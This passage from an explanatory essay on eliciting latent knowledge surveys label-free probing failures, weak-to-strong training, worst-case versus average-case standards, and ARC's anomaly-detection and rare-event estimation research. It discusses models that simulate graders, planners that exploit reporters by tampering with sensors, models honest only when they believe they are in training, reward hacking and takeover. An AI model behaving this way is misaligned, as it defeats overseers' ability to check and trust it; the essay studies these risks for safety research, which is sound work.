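A similar failure occurred with natural data. The team used political statements with two independent labels, whether the statement was factually correct and whether it was left-wing. Every method sorted the statements mostly by political leaning when the prompt was about leaning, and nearly all still sorted them that way when it was about factual correctness. Only some combinations of many probes avoided this.

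These results support Farquhar's prediction for methods beyond CCS, although political leaning is a property of a statement, not anyone's belief about whether it is true. They also show that asking for the truth in plain words may not be enough to elicit it. The labels in a weak-to-strong experiment give at least some information about which concept the developer wants, whereas a label-free method has only the examples and the prompt.

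Canavan and colleagues studied two further conditions that standard tests leave out. One is that bad cases may be rare. They trained on sequences of computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe, then tested whether each method could rank malicious sequences below safe ones. No method that learned from these examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe that learned only from correctly labeled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model but 0.67 on the smaller one. A SmartVault owner would probably face the same problem, with a lot of ordinary footage and few or no thefts.

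The other condition is that some questions have no answer the model could know. The team mixed math solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give confident scores to the math and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the math. A method that treated both kinds of statement alike would get 50%, and every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%. The confidence of these methods would therefore give an owner little warning that an answer had no basis.

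Averaging many probes and combining label-free training with correct labels for an easier task each helped against some of the distracting features, but neither was reliable. The researchers point out that such failures can go unnoticed. Label-free methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, and without them a wrong concept can look just like a right one until it causes damage.

Their evidence has limits too. The Llama models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, and the team tested neither fine-tuning nor weak-to-strong training. The mixture of math and politics was also so artificial that some methods merely separated the two datasets. The experiments show that label-free elicitation can fail when something is more salient than truth, but they don't measure how often this would happen in real use.

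### A test that would separate truth from expert opinion

A stronger test would use questions that even the best-informed people often get wrong, with correct answers from a source other than human judgment. New experimental results would work if the model's pretraining ended before anyone reported them. The experimenter would also need evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge, and could get that evidence by training a copy of the model on correct labels.

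Suppose specialists as a group give the wrong answer to 160 yes-or-no questions, and the copy trained on correct labels gets 130 of these right. The experimenter then trains another copy without labels and scores it on the same 160 questions:

| Number right out of 160 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | It answers as the specialists would |
| Near 80 | It is guessing, or mixes expert opinion with better information |
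| Near 130 | It reports most of what the model can be trained to tell |

A score near 130 would be good evidence that the model is not simulating the specialists, and much better evidence than a high score on TruthfulQA. The experimenter should then repeat the test with a prominent expert opinion in the prompt, as in the math problems with the professor. If the score dropped towards zero, the original success would have depended on the truth being the most salient pattern.

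The model might still be predicting what the experiment will record instead of what happened, much as the SmartVault's predictor forecasts footage. The test therefore needs some cases in which the record is false and the experimenter knows it, like the programs from the measurement-tampering benchmarks in which every sensor indicates that the diamond is present when it is gone. A label-free model that answered "gone" in those cases would be reporting something that the specialists had not said and the instruments had not recorded.

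## What average-case results can show about a worst-case problem

A model could pass that test and still fail on a plan nobody thought to include. ARC would reject the training method for that one failure, even though the failure would barely change an average score. There are good arguments for both the worst-case and average-case standards, and some depend on claims we can check with arithmetic or experiments.

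### Why ARC chose the worst case

Christiano and colleagues mainly worried that a strategy that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, before anyone could develop another. A method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail very quickly once AI is superhuman in key fields, and researchers might get no clear warning. A high average on today's models would then be little evidence about how the method would do on later ones, because all the results come from before the breakdown.

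They also thought that a worst-case solution, if one exists, might be easier to find than one that merely works in practice. Researchers can use greatly simplified examples and try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one of them. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at about 50%.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. Measurement tampering detection, which relies on clues such as traces of failed tampering, is one such strategy.

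The worst-case standard also does little to help developers choose among imperfect methods. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to 32 contest proposals that overcame its published counterexamples, then described new counterexamples to them. A developer who has to train a reporter still needs to know which of these methods fails least often. But the theory does help with testing. Christiano and colleagues argued that knowing where the best strategies could fail helps people decide what to measure, and they expected a practical attempt at ELK to use many of the ideas they had rejected.

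### How much a clean test says about a planner

The case for the worst case does not depend only on sudden breakdowns. It also follows from how a planner uses a reporter.

Suppose a reporter answers questions about 3,000 test plans without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.001$$

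The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That rate is far lower than that of any weak-to-strong student described so far, but a planner that scores a million similar plans could still encounter up to 1,000 undetected failures.

The planner also favors whichever of these plans have the best-looking footage, rather than choosing at random. The table gives an invented example in which actually protecting the diamond is difficult and the reporter approves every plan.

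| | Honest plans | Undetected tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the planner scores | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Share with perfect footage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Plans tied for the top score | about 100 | 500 |

The reporter fails on only one plan in a thousand. But if the planner picks one of the top-scoring plans, it will choose tampering about five times in six, and the owner will probably lose the diamond.

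The figure of 1,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But lowering that limit to one failure per million plans would take about three million tests with no failures, and the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of plans the planner searches. Someone would also need to know the correct answer to every test question.

The mix of test plans matters too. If only 30 of the 3,000 plans involved well-hidden tampering, the clean result would show only that the reporter misses less than about 10% of such cases. This rate is the important one if the planner often finds such plans.

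These limits apply only to plans drawn the same way as the test plans. No number of tests on scenes that people understand would expose a human simulator.

Developers could reduce the danger by having the planner compare fewer plans. If it compared only 100, the chance that any of them was an undetected failure would be at most about 10%, provided that the plans resembled the test plans. Christiano and colleagues considered a related option, not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted results. They worried that such systems might be so effective that someone would build them anyway.

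### The hope that honesty generalizes

Christiano and colleagues describe two beliefs they found among people optimistic about alignment. One is that ELK will be easy, perhaps because reporters trained on easy questions will keep answering honestly. The other is that ELK will be a problem only for superintelligent AI, and that weaker systems can help solve it first. The researchers had not met anyone who expected ELK to be a real problem in practice but was comfortable leaving it unsolved.

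People who expect ELK to be easy believe that inductive bias gives the truthful reporter a large head start, the $B$ of the earlier inequality, for the models developers actually train. ARC's counterexamples show that the truthful reporter could lack this head start for some models, but they cannot show how often training produces such models. Experiments can provide evidence about how often it does, even when they measure only averages.

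A trend would be more informative than a single high score. It would be more reasonable to expect future systems to correct systematic errors if students kept doing so as models grew, as the supervisor's errors became easier to imitate, and as the models' concepts moved further from human ones. The existing evidence is not that encouraging. In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer errors, but average PGR fell to almost zero when the team made the supervisor trivial to imitate.

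The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says machine-learning researchers commonly believe that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because staying honest takes smaller updates than switching to dishonesty would. ARC's counterexample, which it also gave for a series of reporters, is a predictor that develops an entirely new way of making predictions.

Researchers could look for this by saving copies of a model throughout pretraining, updating the same reporter for each copy, and checking the reporter's answers on questions that the supervisor gets systematically wrong. A sudden drop in accuracy as the model gained a new ability would be a real example of what ARC described. Finding no such drop would support the hope, though only for the abilities that the model gained during the experiment.

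Researchers also disagree about how closely today's failures resemble future ones. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), his post on becoming the organization's executive director, Christiano writes that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that hacks into the AI company Hugging Face to get reward and one that tries to take over a government. In his view, the takeover attempt is similar behavior by a smarter model. By contrast, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the misalignment developers have seen so far as the easy version of the problem.

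If Christiano is right, experiments on current models can already reproduce the kind of failure that matters. But current remedies may not keep working, because a more capable model could find ways around them.

### The assumptions behind OpenAI's 2023 plan

OpenAI's 2023 plan reflected a version of the second belief. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the company's work on aligning superhuman AI, proposed to align a model just capable enough to automate alignment research. Developers would check the model with the best available tests, then have it work out how to align much more capable systems. Burns and colleagues adopted this plan and saw weak-to-strong training as one possible way to align the first model.

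They did not claim that good averages alone would justify the plan. They thought researchers should make experiments resemble the future problem increasingly closely, list the remaining differences, and test how much the results depend on each assumption. They also wanted methods to be useful on current models, and suggested aligning GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision. But they warned that alignment research often sacrifices resemblance to the real problem for present usefulness.

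The table lists the plan's main assumptions, beyond the differences between the experiments and the real problem, and relates each one to ELK.

| Assumption | What it would mean for ELK | What weak-to-strong experiments show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models lack long-term goals and do not deceive | The model isn't choosing answers in order to pass the test | They take this for granted |
| Elicited concepts withstand optimization, or need to withstand only a little | A planner doesn't find plans that fool the reporter | Little, because most don't optimize against the student |
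| The concepts people care about are natural to the model | The ontology mismatch is small | Little, because the tasks use human concepts |
| AI becomes superhuman gradually | Developers have time to use moderately superhuman models | Nothing |
| Moderately superhuman models can solve alignment | The gap between supervisor and student stays limited, perhaps to a factor of 10,000 in effective compute | Some students had about ten million times their supervisor's compute, but nobody knows where people fall on that scale |
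| Nobody has to settle hard questions about human values first | Questions can stay concrete | ELK makes the same restriction |

Burns and colleagues didn't think these assumptions necessarily held by default. They wanted researchers to test them, make them true, or prepare for them to fail. ARC's counterexamples mostly challenge the assumptions about optimization and natural concepts, which standard weak-to-strong experiments hardly test.

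Christiano's recent views are closer to the OpenAI plan than the worst-case standard might suggest. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Avoiding this is a less demanding standard than ELK's. He also thinks there is a very good chance that the methods will remain sound in principle but developers will apply them badly.

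He now believes that the large majority of alignment work should go toward building scientific understanding, which he says he underrated in 2016. He presents ARC's research as the most promising single backup plan in case the usual methods fail.

His main concern about those methods is that they could fail together, even if each has good average results. Many of them adjust training so that models generalize well, but very capable models might always learn to do whatever training is most likely to reward, however developers adjust the details. A human simulator, for example, gives the answers that its graders will accept. Burns and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that plans that look different often depend on heavily correlated assumptions.

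### Where average performance is enough

Burns and colleagues describe two ways to use what they elicit. Ideally, developers could turn it into a reward model and safely optimize against it. At the other extreme, people could question the model by hand, as an "oracle", and it might help even if it were not entirely robust.

If the oracle makes no errors on 3,000 test examples, people who then ask it 200 questions like those in the test should expect at most 0.2 failures on average, and the chance of any failure is at most about 18%. That risk is acceptable if an error means an hour of extra work, but not if it could lead someone to run code that gives an attacker control of a data center.

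Average accuracy is therefore a reasonable standard when a single error does little harm, people can find and reverse errors, and nothing searches for inputs that cause them. It would be suitable for sorting bug reports before engineers read them, but not for choosing among a planner's proposals, even if the reporter were more accurate at choosing proposals than at sorting reports.

The OpenAI team suggested eliciting several related concepts and checking that the answers agree. Like other consistency checks, this could expose isolated mistakes, but not wrong answers that agree with each other.

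Alignment research is a difficult case for the OpenAI plan because people may not notice important errors. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano worries that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" optimized for short-term performance. He also thinks people may struggle to understand AI-written solutions quickly enough to trust and use them. If the elicited model had to judge that research, a high average score on familiar problems would not be enough to show that its judgments were reliable.

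### ARC's program after 2021

ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in its original ELK report. It turned to *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which aims to detect when a model produces a normal-looking result for an abnormal reason. In the SmartVault, the predictor usually forecasts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there. If it forecasts the same picture because someone has tampered with the camera, the usual explanation no longer applies. A method that detected this difference could reject the plan without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones.

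Such a detector needs a formal account of what it means to explain a model's behavior. ARC began developing one based on *heuristic arguments*, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof. For example, a researcher might assume that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection.

In 2025, ARC gave this work a more concrete goal. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme:

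1. Build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not.
2. Search for the kinds of input that most often lead to catastrophic outputs.
3. Train the model to make catastrophes on those inputs as rare as possible.

This scheme has two main problems. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, which is essentially the ELK problem again. Even with a perfect detector, developers would have to estimate the probability of very rare events, and random testing is too slow for that.

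Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, and estimating it by random testing would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million samples in total.

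ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that understanding a network's structure is always at least as good as testing it at random. If $M(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$, then an estimate based on $n$ random inputs has an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]/n$. In its simplest form, the principle states that a "mechanistic" estimator can achieve

$$\big(\text{estimate} - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\big)^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]}{n}$$

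in about the same computing time, if it has a short explanation of the network's structure. The explanation could be as large as the network itself and make no sense to a person.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0. Someone then tests 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to about 0.0001, because it has no explanation linking the tested inputs to the others. Under the same rule, passing 3,000 tests would not be enough reason to trust a reporter.

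ARC expects that even if a mechanistic estimator only matches sampling in general, it will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The talk *Low probability estimation* covered earlier work by current and former ARC researchers. In that work, white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, beat naive sampling.

### Whether ARC still aims at the worst case

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by researcher Mike Winer, describes ARC's current plan to monitor training for new structure in the model, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Winer wants the estimator to be adversarially robust, meaning it should stay accurate even if the model has learned to hide its behavior.

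The goal is therefore still ambitious, but the mathematics now includes averages. The table compares ARC's successive standards with that of weak-to-strong experiments.

| Standard | Must hold for every | Averages over |
|---|---|---|
| ELK, 2021 | Plausible predictor, unambiguous question and situation | Nothing |
| Matching sampling, main version, 2025 | Architecture and setting of the network's parameters | Random contexts for the question |
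| Matching sampling with training, 2025 | Architecture and training algorithm | Randomness in training, and contexts |
| Matching sampling, average-case version, 2026 | Architecture | Random settings of the parameters |
| Weak-to-strong experiments | Nothing | Chosen models, tasks and test questions |

ARC does not demand success on every finished network because some may be impossible to analyze. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code except how it behaves. If a model's parameters were scrambled this way, analyzing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the model during training and record its structure as it forms. Winer describes part of this work as an attempt to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones.

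ARC is willing to rely on averages about the outside world but not about the model. Developers have to use sampling to measure how often people ask for homework help, for example, because no analysis of a network can reveal it. Winer considers this sampling safe because nothing has optimized the world to look good to us, whereas training may have optimized the model to do so.

Most results so far concern simple networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an algorithm for estimating the average output of networks with random parameters, and Winer reports that it is more efficient than sampling. ARC has started a public contest to improve these algorithms. For trained networks, ARC had made substantial progress by 2025 on the narrow case of two-layer networks with only one trained layer. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and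 using it in an estimate.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance of efficiently finding explanations for neural networks below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes one answer to doubts about finding explanations: similar objections would seem to show that gradient descent could never learn a compact theory from data.

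ELK has become less central to ARC's work. Winer says that mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly "on the back burner", and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He also says ARC has hardly worked recently on the technical problem of separating making the world good from making the user believe it is good. Christiano still hopes to define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations, but says this approach is far from complete.

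ARC therefore still aims for methods that would work even if training always produced models that try to exploit it. But it now mostly studies how to estimate rare behavior, which would help with a planner. It has postponed work on recognizing a theft that looks normal to every human viewer, so its current research would solve only part of the 2021 problem even if it succeeded.

### Which results count most

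A higher mean PGR is the weakest evidence of progress on ELK. It shows that a method got more of the chosen questions right, but the gain could come from leakage, a weaker supervisor or better simulation of competent people. It is most useful for choosing which methods to put through a harder test.

Success is considerably better evidence when the student could easily have imitated the supervisor's errors. Comparing the student with a model that openly imitates the supervisor can rule out that the student was merely bad at copying. If a method succeeded when the errors were common human misconceptions, it would have passed a test much closer to ELK, although people would still know the correct answers.

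An experimenter could test the student under optimization by letting a planner search through 100, then 10,000, then a million candidate plans, and measuring how often the student approves a bad plan among those the planner chooses. A rate that stayed low as the search grew would be stronger evidence than a low average error on randomly chosen plans. If the rate rose steadily, the trend would show roughly how much search the student could withstand. The result would still depend on the planner, because a better one might find plans that this one missed.

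A demonstrated failure can be more conclusive than any of these successes. If a trained model clearly has the latent knowledge to answer a question and its reporter clearly gives the wrong answer, that one case is enough to show that the method is not a worst-case solution. Nobody can object that the case is implausible, because it has happened. The label-free probes that reported a character's opinion instead of the truth came close to this, though the researchers acknowledged a simpler explanation for some of the results. A failure doesn't show how common the problem is, so it need not stop developers from using the method where errors do little harm, but it gives them a specific case that the next method has to handle.

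The most valuable result would be an explanation of why training favors the direct translator, precise enough to predict when it would stop doing so. It would have to account for the source of the head start $B$ and how $B$ changes with more data, stranger concepts or a more predictable supervisor. Experimenters could test the explanation by predicting, before training, when a student would start to copy its supervisor. Existing theorems don't provide this explanation, because they mostly assume the student cannot imitate its supervisor well. Christiano hopes that ARC's methods could eventually be used to predict, for example, that a model will become less accurate in new situations because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.
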